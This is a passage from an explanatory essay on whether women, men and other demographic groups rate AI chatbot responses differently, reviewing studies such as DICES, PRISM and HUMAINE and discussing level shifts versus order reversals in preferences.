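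Some of the variation between countries may come from how people answer questionnaires. To explain a similar pattern in personality and vocational interests, Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that people in countries with stronger gender stereotypes may compare themselves mainly with their own sex. A woman there might call herself "fairly gentle" because she is average for a woman, and a man might say the same because he is average for a man. Their answers would then hide a real difference. Whether or not this explains the variation, annotators from one country are a poor guide to the size of the gender difference in another.

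### Differences of kind or of degree

An average difference doesn't show whether women and men form two distinct psychological types. Taxometric analysis tests whether people fall into separate categories or vary along a continuum. *Men and Women Are From Earth* (Carothers and Reis, 2012) applied it to 122 measures from 13 studies with 13,301 participants.

They illustrate the idea with height and hair length. Suppose the two are unrelated within each sex. In a mixed group, tall people will still tend to have short hair, because most of them are men. When several measures are related in the whole population but hardly related within each of two groups, the groups may be real categories. By contrast, A students and B students are not separate kinds of people, because the examiner chose where to put the line between the grades.

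One taxometric procedure sorts people by their score on one measure and splits them into a higher and a lower group at many different points. At each split, it compares the two groups' averages on a second measure. If there are two distinct categories, the difference in averages is usually largest at the split that best separates the categories, so a graph of the differences has a peak. If people differ only by degree, the graph is flat or U-shaped. Carothers and Reis also used two other procedures, and compared the results with simulated data for both possibilities.

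The researchers first checked that the method could detect the sexes. It found two categories in athletics results, in body measurements, and in how much people enjoyed activities such as boxing, golf, scrapbooking and cosmetics. For nearly all the psychological measures, including empathy, sexual attitudes, interest in science and the main personality traits, the results favoured a continuum. On an index where 0 indicates a clear continuum and 1 indicates clear categories, the psychological measures averaged 0.30, 0.39 and 0.35 under the three procedures. When they combined all the psychological scales that one group of students had completed, the index was between 0.47 and 0.49, which is inconclusive.

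Del Giudice argues that the sexes differed too little on the psychological measures for the test to work. Taxometric procedures lose sensitivity when groups differ by less than about 1.2 standard deviations, and the differences on almost all the measures were smaller than that. Carothers and Reis acknowledged the problem and responded by using measures on which the sexes differed significantly, and by checking whether simulated categories would look different from a simulated continuum. In a few analyses, the simulations were too similar to tell apart.

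Women and men fell into clear categories on the activities, but Carothers and Reis had kept only activities on which the sexes differed by at least one standard deviation. They note that a more representative list might have given a more ambiguous result.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that knowing any one of these traits does little to help predict a person's sex or their other traits. It is weaker evidence that women and men would still not form distinct groups if researchers combined many narrower measures, and it provides little evidence about clusters unrelated to gender.

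### Whether small differences add up

Del Giudice and colleagues did combine narrower measures. They used a personality questionnaire that 10,261 Americans had completed in 1993, which measures 15 traits. The average difference on a single trait was 0.26. To combine the traits, the researchers calculated the Mahalanobis distance, D, which is the multivariate version of d:

D = √(dᵀR⁻¹d),

where d is the list of differences on the individual traits and R is the table of correlations between the traits. If the traits are uncorrelated, this is just the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For example, 25 uncorrelated traits that each differ by 0.3 give a D of 0.3 × √25 = 1.5. The sexes would overlap by 88 per cent on every trait but by only 45 per cent on the best combination of all 25.

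D was 1.49 for people's actual scores. The researchers then used a statistical model to remove measurement error, which raised D to 2.71. They reported this as an overlap of 10 per cent, calculated as a share of the combined area of both distributions. The overlap is about 18 per cent by the measure in the table above.

A comparison with faces helps explain this result. Men and women overlap considerably in individual features such as mouth width or forehead height, but Del Giudice notes that observers can tell the sexes apart from photographs with more than 95 per cent accuracy by using the combination of features.

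Hyde replied that D is calculated from whichever weighted combination of traits separates the sexes most, so a large enough set of measures will produce a big difference. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this reply in *Controversy about average personality differences between men and women* (2012) and agrees with the mathematics, but he considers the analysis a reasonable description of the data as long as nobody treats it as evidence about evolution. He would like to see the same calculation for young and old people, or Democrats and Republicans. Without such comparisons, it is hard to know whether 2.71 is unusual.

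Del Giudice accepts that D is meaningful only for a coherent set of traits, and that adding irrelevant ones can inflate it. He considers personality traits a coherent set. He also calculated that the difference was about as concentrated as if two or three of the 15 traits had produced all of it. The biggest contributor was sensitivity, which contrasts sentimental, tender-minded people with unsentimental, tough-minded ones. Without it, the corrected D was still 1.71.

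Both sides can be right. Women and men overlap heavily on most single traits, but a combination of traits can still identify a person's sex fairly well. The size of the combined difference depends on the correction for measurement error. Del Giudice cites two later studies of personality whose average differences, without that correction, were 1.12 and 1.24. At those values, the best combination of traits would correctly identify a person's sex a little over 70 per cent of the time.

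### From traits to choices between responses

D can be large even when women and men differ little in which responses they choose. A person's choice between two responses depends on how much more they prefer one to the other. Many traits may influence that margin, but not necessarily in the combination that best separates women from men.

Suppose that the same 25 uncorrelated traits each have an equally strong influence on whether someone prefers response A or B. If every trait drew women towards A and men towards B, the average margins for women and men would differ by 1.5 standard deviations. But if each trait were equally likely to draw women towards either response and men towards the other, most of these effects would cancel out, and the typical difference would be about 0.3 standard deviations, the same as for a single trait. Mistakes and differences in knowledge would add variation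 within each sex, which would make the difference in standard deviations smaller still.

Even a small difference can produce an order reversal if opinion is closely divided. The table below shows how many women and men prefer A as it becomes more popular overall, assuming equal numbers of women and men and a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between their margins.

| Average margin in favour of A | Women who prefer A | Men who prefer A |
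|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 74% | 64% |
| 1 standard deviation | 87% | 80% |

Most women and most men prefer different responses only in the first row. If gender differences in feedback are about as large as those in values, we should expect them to change the size of the majority more often than which response the majority prefers. Most women and most men should prefer different responses mainly when both groups are closely divided, and in those cases many women and many men would disagree with either ranking.

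This prediction is uncertain because most of the evidence on values and personality comes from people's descriptions of themselves, which may not match what they choose. Hyde gives the example of anxiety, where questionnaires found differences of up to 0.32, but a study of children's distress while a needle was inserted found no significant difference. Del Giudice and colleagues reply that differences in aggression are about as large when researchers observe behaviour as when people describe themselves. How closely people's descriptions match their choices probably depends on the trait.

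A questionnaire could miss a difference between women and men if people compare themselves only with their own sex. For example, a woman might describe herself as "fairly gentle" relative to other women. Asking her to choose between two responses could reveal more of the difference, because she only has to decide whether she prefers the gentler one.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone's views on power or benevolence have little effect on which of two explanations of a spreadsheet formula they prefer, but their attitude to casual sex could easily affect how they judge dating advice. If most prompts were about spreadsheets, an average over all prompts could hide a difference between how women and men judge dating advice.

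## Experiments in which different groups rate the same responses

The most direct way to look for gender differences is to have women and men rate the same responses. Researchers have mostly done this with offensive, sexist or unsafe text. They expected people to disagree about such text, so the gaps they found are probably larger than those for everyday requests.

### Women's and men's ratings of gender-related responses

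In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 annotators in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. About half were women and half were men, and 18 used they/them pronouns. Each annotator rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

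The researchers took all their prompts from existing collections of provocative prompts, which they searched for gender-related keywords, and had a chatbot without safety filters answer the ones they selected. For some responses, they told the chatbot to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy. In one case, a user rudely asks why women are so annoying, and the chatbot replies that women are "a blessing and a gift to humanity" and praises them as caring and nurturing. Annotators might disagree about whether this reply is a polite correction or a stereotype.

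Ali and colleagues merged the five points of the scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" and fitted an ordinal mixed model, which treats ratings as ordered categories. The model estimated separate effects for gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country, while allowing some individuals to be stricter than others. The table below shows how men's odds of giving a higher rating compare with women's. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large if women and men actually rated alike.

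| Quality | Men's odds divided by women's | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.01 | 0.86 |

Ali and colleagues summarise the first two rows as men rating responses 18 per cent less toxic and 20.9 per cent less stereotypically biased. These percentages are changes in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 50 per cent of women agree that a response is toxic, their odds are 1 and men's are 0.82, which means that 45 per cent of men agree. If 10 per cent of women agree, so do about 8 per cent of men. The gap between otherwise similar women and men is at most about 5 percentage points for toxicity and 6 for stereotypical bias.

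These gaps are about 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, the unit used in the previous section, and each accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in how people judge the same response. They are close to the median difference of 0.15 that Schwartz and Rubel found between women's and men's values, even though the prompts in this experiment were about gender.

The other three rows don't prove that women and men agree. For helpfulness, the result is compatible with men's odds being from about 7 per cent lower to 24 per cent higher than women's, so men could find the responses more helpful by a gap as large as the one for toxicity.

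The gaps between ethnic groups were larger than those between genders. Black annotators had 58 per cent higher odds than White annotators of giving a higher rating for sensitivity, and 44 per cent higher odds for emotional awareness. Conservatives' odds were higher than liberals' by 28 per cent for sensitivity and 27 per cent for emotional awareness. Annotators aged 51 to 60 had 41 per cent lower odds than the youngest group of giving a higher rating for helpfulness, but the 46 annotators over 60 showed no clear difference, so this isn't a steady trend with age. The researchers estimated 70 effects, of which seven were significant. Three or four would appear significant by chance if no groups differed, so some of the weaker results may be flukes, though the two gender results are among the stronger ones.

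### Level shift or order reversal?

The analysis can't determine whether women and men ranked the responses differently, because it has a single term for gender, which changes men's odds by the same factor for every response. Suppose that 50 per cent of women consider one response toxic and 20 per cent consider another toxic. The model then predicts 45 and 17 per cent for men, which puts the two responses in the same order. If women and men ranked some responses in opposite orders, the gender term would capture only the average gap between them.

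A test for order reversals has to check whether the gender gap changes from one response to another (a later section explains how). Ali and colleagues collected ratings from an average of only 3.1 annotators per response, too few to compare women and men on each response. Comparing them on each type of response would be more practical, because each of the five sets of instructions given to the chatbot should have produced roughly a thousand ratings of each quality. Men might, for example, be more lenient than women only towards responses written from a patriarchal point of view. Ali and colleagues don't report this comparison.

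A level shift is the simpler explanation, and the small size of the average gap is consistent with it, but the question remains open.

Even a pure level shift can matter if developers use ratings to decide whether a response is acceptable. If 52 per cent of women consider a response toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that 47 per cent of men would agree. A filter that blocks whatever most annotators call toxic would then block the response if all the annotators were women and allow it if they were all men. The shift would not affect a reward model trained on choices between responses.

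Most of the disagreement was between people of the same gender. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Splitting the annotators by gender would therefore leave a great deal of disagreement within each group. Splitting them by politics or ethnicity would do little better, since alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators.

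### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose ratings a developer uses. They used DPO to train seven fairly small language models on women's toxicity ratings and, separately, on an equal number of men's ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. Responses from the models trained on women's ratings scored about 0.035 lower on average. The two sets of responses did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

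The choice of annotators therefore had a small effect on how the models behaved. But the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge all the models by the same standard, and didn't ask women and men which model they preferred. If both groups prefer less toxic responses, the models trained on women's ratings could be better for everyone.

A level shift alone might be enough to produce this result. DPO learns from pairs in which one response has a better rating than the other. An annotator who sees little toxicity anywhere may give both responses the lowest toxicity rating, and DPO cannot learn a preference from a tie. Men's ratings could then contain less usable information about toxicity even if men and women would rank the responses identically.

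The results for politics and ethnicity fit this explanation. Conservative and Black annotators gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and White annotators, yet models trained on the conservative and Black annotators' ratings scored about 0.05 lower for it. In all three comparisons, the model trained on ratings from the group that judged the original responses more favourably did worse. Ali and colleagues conclude that demographic groups "differ fundamentally" in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality. Their data don't establish this, because they don't distinguish between groups ranking responses differently and one group rating more strictly than another.

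How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than the annotators' gender. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every individual rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each response, 0.158 when they used the majority's rating, and 0.039 when they used only responses on which everyone agreed. Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it provided more training data. But averaging also worked much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per response.

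### Safety ratings with many annotators per response

Comparing women's and men's opinions of a single response requires far more than three annotators. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into giving unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 annotators for careless work, such as answering too quickly or giving every conversation the same label, which left 57 women and 47 men from several ethnic and age groups.

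The annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating of the conversation was "unsafe". Of all the overall ratings, 33 per cent were "unsafe" and just over 60 per cent were "safe". For a second set of 990 conversations, the researchers recruited 173 annotators in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

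Everyone in the first group judged all 350 conversations, so researchers can use the dataset to test whether women and men rank them differently. Aroyo and colleagues didn't run this test in the paper that introduced the dataset. They compared the total numbers of ratings that women and men gave in each category, which can show whether one group gave higher ratings overall but not whether the two groups put the conversations in a different order.

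The majority rating from ordinary annotators differed from the label given by Google's safety experts on 34 per cent of the dataset's 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. A developer who balanced the annotators by gender would still have to decide whether to follow them or the experts.

### Combinations of traits

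Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both sets of conversations together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, using about 101,000 overall ratings from 252 annotators. They illustrate how groups differ with a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 annotators who judged it, 61 considered it unsafe.

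| Group | Share who judged the conversation unsafe |
|---|---|
| Black annotators | 70% |
| White annotators | 36% |
| Generation X or older | 67% |
| Generation Z | 55% |
| Women | 61% |
| Men | 55% |

The 6-point gap between women and men could easily be due to chance, because with 57 women and 47 men the margin of error is about 19 points. The 34-point gap between Black and White annotators exceeds its margin of error of about 27 points. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and a typical conversation may divide people much less.

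Looking at one trait at a time can also miss differences. Suppose that in one ethnic group women are 10 percentage points more likely than men to call a conversation unsafe, and in another group of the same size they are 10 points less likely. The overall gender gap is then zero. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe how belonging to several social groups at once can shape people's experiences in ways that no single group membership explains.

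Homan and colleagues used hierarchical models to look for such combinations. These models estimate an overall effect and a deviation for each group or individual, and shrink poorly measured deviations towards zero so that a few unusual ratings aren't mistaken for a large group difference. The researchers found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. The average gap between women and men would therefore describe these annotators poorly.

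The degree of harm in a conversation affected every ethnic group's ratings, but it affected those of Indigenous and South Asian annotators more strongly. This is more than a level shift, because the gap between groups changes with the degree of harm. It isn't an order reversal if every group still considers the more harmful conversations less safe. For example, Group A might call 20 per cent of mild conversations and 40 per cent of extreme ones unsafe, while Group B calls 20 per cent of mild conversations and 60 per cent of extreme ones unsafe.

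Some of these groups were very small. Only 10 annotators were Indigenous, yet the researchers report an effect of education specific to them. Shrinking uncertain estimates reduces the risk of exaggerating a difference, but 10 people are still too few to represent a population. The researchers also excluded 31 annotators as unreliable. One warning sign was unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators, although the researchers inspected each case before removing anyone. This filter could still have removed some people whose opinions were sincere but rare.

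### The text and the annotator

*DICES* and the study by Ali and colleagues both used chatbot responses. Researchers have compared women's and men's judgements of internet comments for longer, and there is more evidence about them. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) analysed Wikipedia comments that both women and men had labelled. Women labelled 16.4 per cent as toxic, and men 12.1 per cent. Women also identified more comments as aggressive and as personal attacks. The toxicity gap between native and non-native English speakers was slightly larger, at 16.9 against 11.8 per cent. Women were stricter than men, as in the later study of chatbot responses, but these percentages don't show whether women and men ranked the comments differently.

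A more recent study of tweets found no reliable gender gap. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), six annotators judged whether each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets was sexist. In a simple analysis, women were very slightly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist, and the difference was statistically significant. But this analysis treated every label as independent, even though labels from the same person or about the same tweet tend to be similar.

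When the researchers accounted for this, women's odds were 1.06 times men's. The estimated gap had grown, but so had its margin of error, and the gap was no longer significant. The same issue may affect the gender results of Ali and colleagues. Their model accounts for differences between annotators and between the five sets of instructions, which they call "contexts". If it doesn't also account for differences between individual responses, its p-values may be too low.

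Mohammadi and colleagues report that demographic traits explain 8 per cent of the variation in labels and that the content of the tweets is the dominant factor. Their figures support the second claim but not the first. A logistic model like theirs has a fixed residual variance of 3.29, which represents variation that the model leaves unexplained. Adding it to the variances they report gives the following shares:

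| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Languages | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The first three sources add up to 92.3 per cent, the figure the researchers attribute to the tweets. The remaining 8 per cent is the residual. The calculation leaves out the effects of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, so it can't show how much variation they explain. It does show that individual annotators differed considerably even after the model accounted for their demographic traits.

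The share of variation in ratings due to content also depends on which texts the researchers chose. If some tweets are openly sexist and others are harmless, people will agree about most of them, and content will explain nearly all the variation. A reward model often has to compare two responses that the same chatbot wrote to the same prompt. These are usually more alike than two random tweets, so differences between annotators could influence their preferences more.

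Some other demographic effects were large but hard to interpret. The odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators, but only 0.06 times as high for annotators in Africa as for those in Europe. Together, these estimates imply that a Black annotator in Africa had about 0.3 times the odds of a White annotator in Europe. If most of the annotators in Africa were Black, the data can't separate the two effects well, so neither estimate is reliable on its own.

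### A friendly chatbot and a direct one

Offensive text is a small part of what people see from chatbots, but every conversation has a tone. Stereotypes suggest that women might prefer a warm chatbot and men a businesslike one. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested this with 312 people in the United States, about half of them women. Participants had to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a friendly, encouraging version or a brief, direct one. Both versions gave directions for the same route.

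The friendly version did better overall. Participants who used it had an average satisfaction score of 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct version, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. They also found the embassy more often, 76 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent. (A further 158 people followed written instructions without a chatbot and were more successful than either group.)

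The researchers tested whether the effect of tone depended on gender by adding an interaction between the two to their models. The interaction was not significant for satisfaction (p = 0.43) or success (p = 0.14). The friendly version raised women's satisfaction by an estimated 6.8 points and men's by 3.9. The 2.9-point difference is within its margin of error of about 7 points, so it doesn't show that women and men reacted differently, even though only the women's increase was statistically significant on its own.

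Because of this uncertainty, the experiment is weak evidence that tone matters equally to women and men. It is better evidence against an order reversal, which would require men to be more satisfied, on average, with the direct version. The 95 per cent confidence interval for men runs from about 1 point in favour of the direct version to 9 points in favour of the friendly one, so a strong average preference for directness among men is unlikely, at least in this task. The result for finding the embassy is less conclusive. The estimate for men also favours the friendly version, but it is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable advantage for the direct one.

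Satisfaction was more closely related to experience with chatbots than to gender. For each step up a seven-point scale of how often people used chatbots, satisfaction was 2.6 points higher, so the most frequent users scored about 15 points higher than the least frequent users. But they were less likely to find the embassy. A developer who trained a reward model on the satisfaction of frequent users could therefore overestimate how well the chatbot helps people complete a task.

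Each participant in this experiment used only one version of the chatbot. The averages suggest that women and men would both rank the friendly version first, but can't show how many women or men would choose the direct one if they could compare the two.

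## What people say they want and which responses they choose

A developer can find out what people want from a chatbot by asking them or by recording which of several responses they pick. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did both with the same 1,500 people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Researchers can therefore use PRISM to check whether women and men say they want different things, and whether people's choices match what they say they want.

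### A survey linked to conversations

Participants first completed a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education and country. They used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and wrote a few sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI system.

Most of them (1,396) then talked to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about a subject that divides people in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-scoring model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. The dataset links each score to the survey answers of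 the person who gave it.

### Who takes part

PRISM is well balanced by gender, with 757 men, 718 women and 21 non-binary people, but less balanced in other ways. Half the participants were under 35, 59 per cent had a university degree and 65 per cent were White. They were born in 75 countries, but 42 per cent were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and about half of the countries had fewer than five participants each. Only 31 participants were Muslim and five were Hindu, so PRISM provides little evidence about differences between religions.

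The pool of available workers explains much of this. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific and required participants to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born. About 70 per cent of the workers who qualified lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all those in Africa lived in South Africa. The researchers limited recruitment from the countries with the most workers, but they could only recruit people who were on the platform.

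They also tried to match the American and British samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender together. This is difficult with about 300 people per country, because a proportional sample would include less than one person from some combinations. They had nobody from others, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54. After they adjusted the samples as well as they could, 230 Americans and 243 Britons remained.

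Groups also differed in what they talked about. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Eleven per cent of the links the researchers tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the about 1 per cent expected by chance alone.

These differences make ratings harder to compare. If women give a model lower scores than men do, they may have different tastes, or the model may respond poorly on the subjects they raised. Some participants asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question still preferred different responses, although this doesn't show that their preferences differed by group.

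### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that all 1,500 participants wrote. A researcher read each participant's instructions and recorded which values the participant asked for or rejected. The values came from an existing framework based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, the same theory behind the 70-country comparison of women and men. The researchers added two values that came up often: human-like behaviour and seeking a relationship with the user.

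Forty-nine per cent of participants asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. The table below shows how often participants requested the most popular values for which the researchers estimated a gender gap. The gaps compare men with everyone else, nearly all of whom were women, and adjust for characteristics such as age, education and region.

| Value | Share who asked for it | Gap for men, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
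|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | −5 | −10 to +1 |
| Friendliness and support | 23% | −12.5 | −17 to −8 |
| Usefulness | 22% | +2 | −3 to +7 |
| Politeness | 22% | −5.6 | −11 to −1 |
| Keeping people safe | 21% | +3 | −2 to +8 |
| Being easy to understand | 19% | +1 | −3 to +6 |
| Adapting to the user | 12% | −3 | −6 to +1 |
| Fairness | 12% | −3 | −7 to 0 |

The clearest gap is for friendliness: an estimated 30 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men asked for a friendly or supportive AI system. If we assume that the wish for friendliness follows a bell curve in each sex, and that people mention it once it is strong enough, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. That is larger than the median difference of 0.15 between women's and men's values. But gender accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who asked for friendliness, and most women didn't mention it.

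People with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and 9 points less likely to ask for friendliness. Participants from German-speaking and neighbouring countries were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty and weighing evidence. Non-binary participants were 30 points more likely than women to ask for safety, but there were only 21 non-binary participants, so the true gap could be anywhere from 9 to 50 points.

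### How far to trust the gender gaps

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and describe their regressions as exploratory. They tested more than a dozen values, and for many of them they used the same answers to choose which characteristics to include and to estimate their effects. Both steps make chance findings more likely. The friendliness gap is more than five times its standard error, so it would remain significant after any reasonable correction. The politeness gap might not, because its p-value is 0.019 in the paper's text and 0.009 in its results table, and neither is low enough after correcting for the number of values tested.

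The categories were also somewhat subjective. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. A language model coded the same sample and agreed slightly more with the human coding, at 0.55.

Friendliness was one of the categories that the two coders understood differently. If the coding errors were unrelated to participants' gender, they would shrink the measured gap, so they probably didn't create it. But they make it less clear what women were asking for more often. The category ranges from a system that is simply "helpful" to one that acts as a virtual friend.

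The table is also limited by the question, which participants answered in about 40 words each with whatever came to mind. A man who left out politeness may want it just as much as a woman who asked for it, but take it for granted. The table therefore shows which wishes women and men think of first, and it could show a gap between them even if they prefer the same responses.

### Shared words and open disagreements

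Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that even people who want truthfulness disagree about what it means. Most people who asked for it used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought other people were suppressing. The researchers conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all these preferences.

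Their evidence shows that people describe truth differently, but not that they would rank responses differently. A response that states the expert consensus, cites its sources and summarises the main objections could satisfy the first two groups. Conflict is more likely with the third group, for instance over vaccines. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

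People asked for opposite things on two other subjects. Human-like behaviour came up in 229 answers, of which 131 were in favour, 76 against and 22 mixed. Some participants wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, while one called the idea "very creepy". Guardrails, the rules that stop a chatbot from producing certain content, came up in 162 answers, of which 106 were in favour, 38 against and 18 mixed.

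Views on guardrails are good candidates for order reversals, because a response can't both refuse a request and fulfil it. Among people who mentioned guardrails, men were about 26 percentage points less likely than others to be clearly in favour. When the researchers left out mixed answers, the gap was 21 points and just short of statistical significance. Only about one in ten participants mentioned guardrails. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and we can't tell from it how women and men in general feel about guardrails.

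### Choosing a chatbot for everyone else

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's ratings from the American and British samples to simulate how well a chatbot chosen by one group of people suits everyone else. They repeatedly drew 100 people, sometimes from the whole sample and sometimes only from men, from White people or from people aged 45 and over. For each draw, they found the model those 100 people had rated highest on average, then calculated how the whole sample, and groups within it such as everyone who wasn't male, had rated that model.

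Americans as a whole tended to do worse when only men chose than when a mixed group did. More generally, people outside the group that chose tended to do worse. Letting only White people choose appeared slightly better for the average American but worse for people who weren't White.

These results are consistent with a gender difference in preferences but don't prove one. Even if women and men had identical tastes and their ratings differed only by chance, women would tend to do worse when only men chose the model than when a mixed group did, because the mixed group includes some of the women whose ratings are then used to evaluate the chosen model. To rule this out, researchers could divide people into two groups randomly and check whether the excluded group lost less than when they divided people by gender.

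Kirk and colleagues also found that no model satisfied a majority. When the most popular model in the American sample competed with three others, participants chose it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had picked at random. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone's preferences. That may be true, but people with identical tastes could also produce the 45 per cent figure if the best response came from different models in different conversations.

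Model rankings varied widely between regions. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among participants from Africa. But PRISM includes only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and the researchers found that random samples of 100 people produce noisy rankings. They also highlighted the largest rise and fall in each group, which exaggerates the typical change.

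### HUMAINE: 23,404 people and 28 models

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work at Prolific, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for a project called HUMAINE. Each participant chose a subject and talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, with every message sent to both models. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

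The researchers recruited people in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. They didn't analyse gender, so the largest study of this kind can't show whether women and men prefer different models.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, came first overall. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues calculated how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank:

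| Characteristic | Average change in rank (out of 28 models) |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 |

The clearest example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Older people in both countries ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. They also declared ties more often, in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 9.7 per cent for the youngest group.

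### How much movement could be chance?

Ranks within a group would differ from the overall ranks even if all groups had the same preferences, because each group's results depend on a limited number of comparisons. Petrova and colleagues report the average changes in rank without estimating how much change to expect by chance, but their sample sizes allow a rough estimate.

Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. With 2,200 comparisons of two models each, every one of the 28 models appears in about 160, so its win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 25 to 75 per cent, neighbouring models would be less than 2 points apart, and chance alone would shift ranks by between one and a half and two places on average.

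The published ranks probably contain less noise than this, because HUMAINE's hierarchical model pulls each group's estimates towards the overall result. Still, the average changes for politics and ethnicity are small enough that chance could explain much or all of them.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the change of 2.8 places across age groups. The groups were of similar size, so noise should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally. The figure for ethnicity includes noise and any real differences, which suggests that noise contributes no more than about 1.3 places. However, a hierarchical model shrinks deviations less where it detects more variation, so it may also have left more noise in the estimates for age.

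Even a real change of 2.8 places may reflect only a small difference in preferences. In the example with evenly spaced models, it corresponds to about 5 percentage points in win rate, so a model that wins half its comparisons overall would win about 45 or 55 per cent of them in a particular age group. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so even smaller differences could reorder them.

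Because participants chose their own subjects, older people may have asked about different things, as they did in PRISM, and preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was better at those things. Younger people might then agree with them about any given pair of responses. In that case one reward model could suit both age groups, because a reward model scores each response given its prompt.

### Opposed values in five countries

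Researchers can remove this uncertainty by giving everyone the same prompts and responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did this, which the team ran before its work on a feedback dataset called Community Alignment. (A different team wrote *Diverging Preferences*.) The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

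The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them in a local language. Every prompt came with four responses. Two expressed opposed values, one balanced the two, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta, where the researchers worked. Participants picked the response they liked best.

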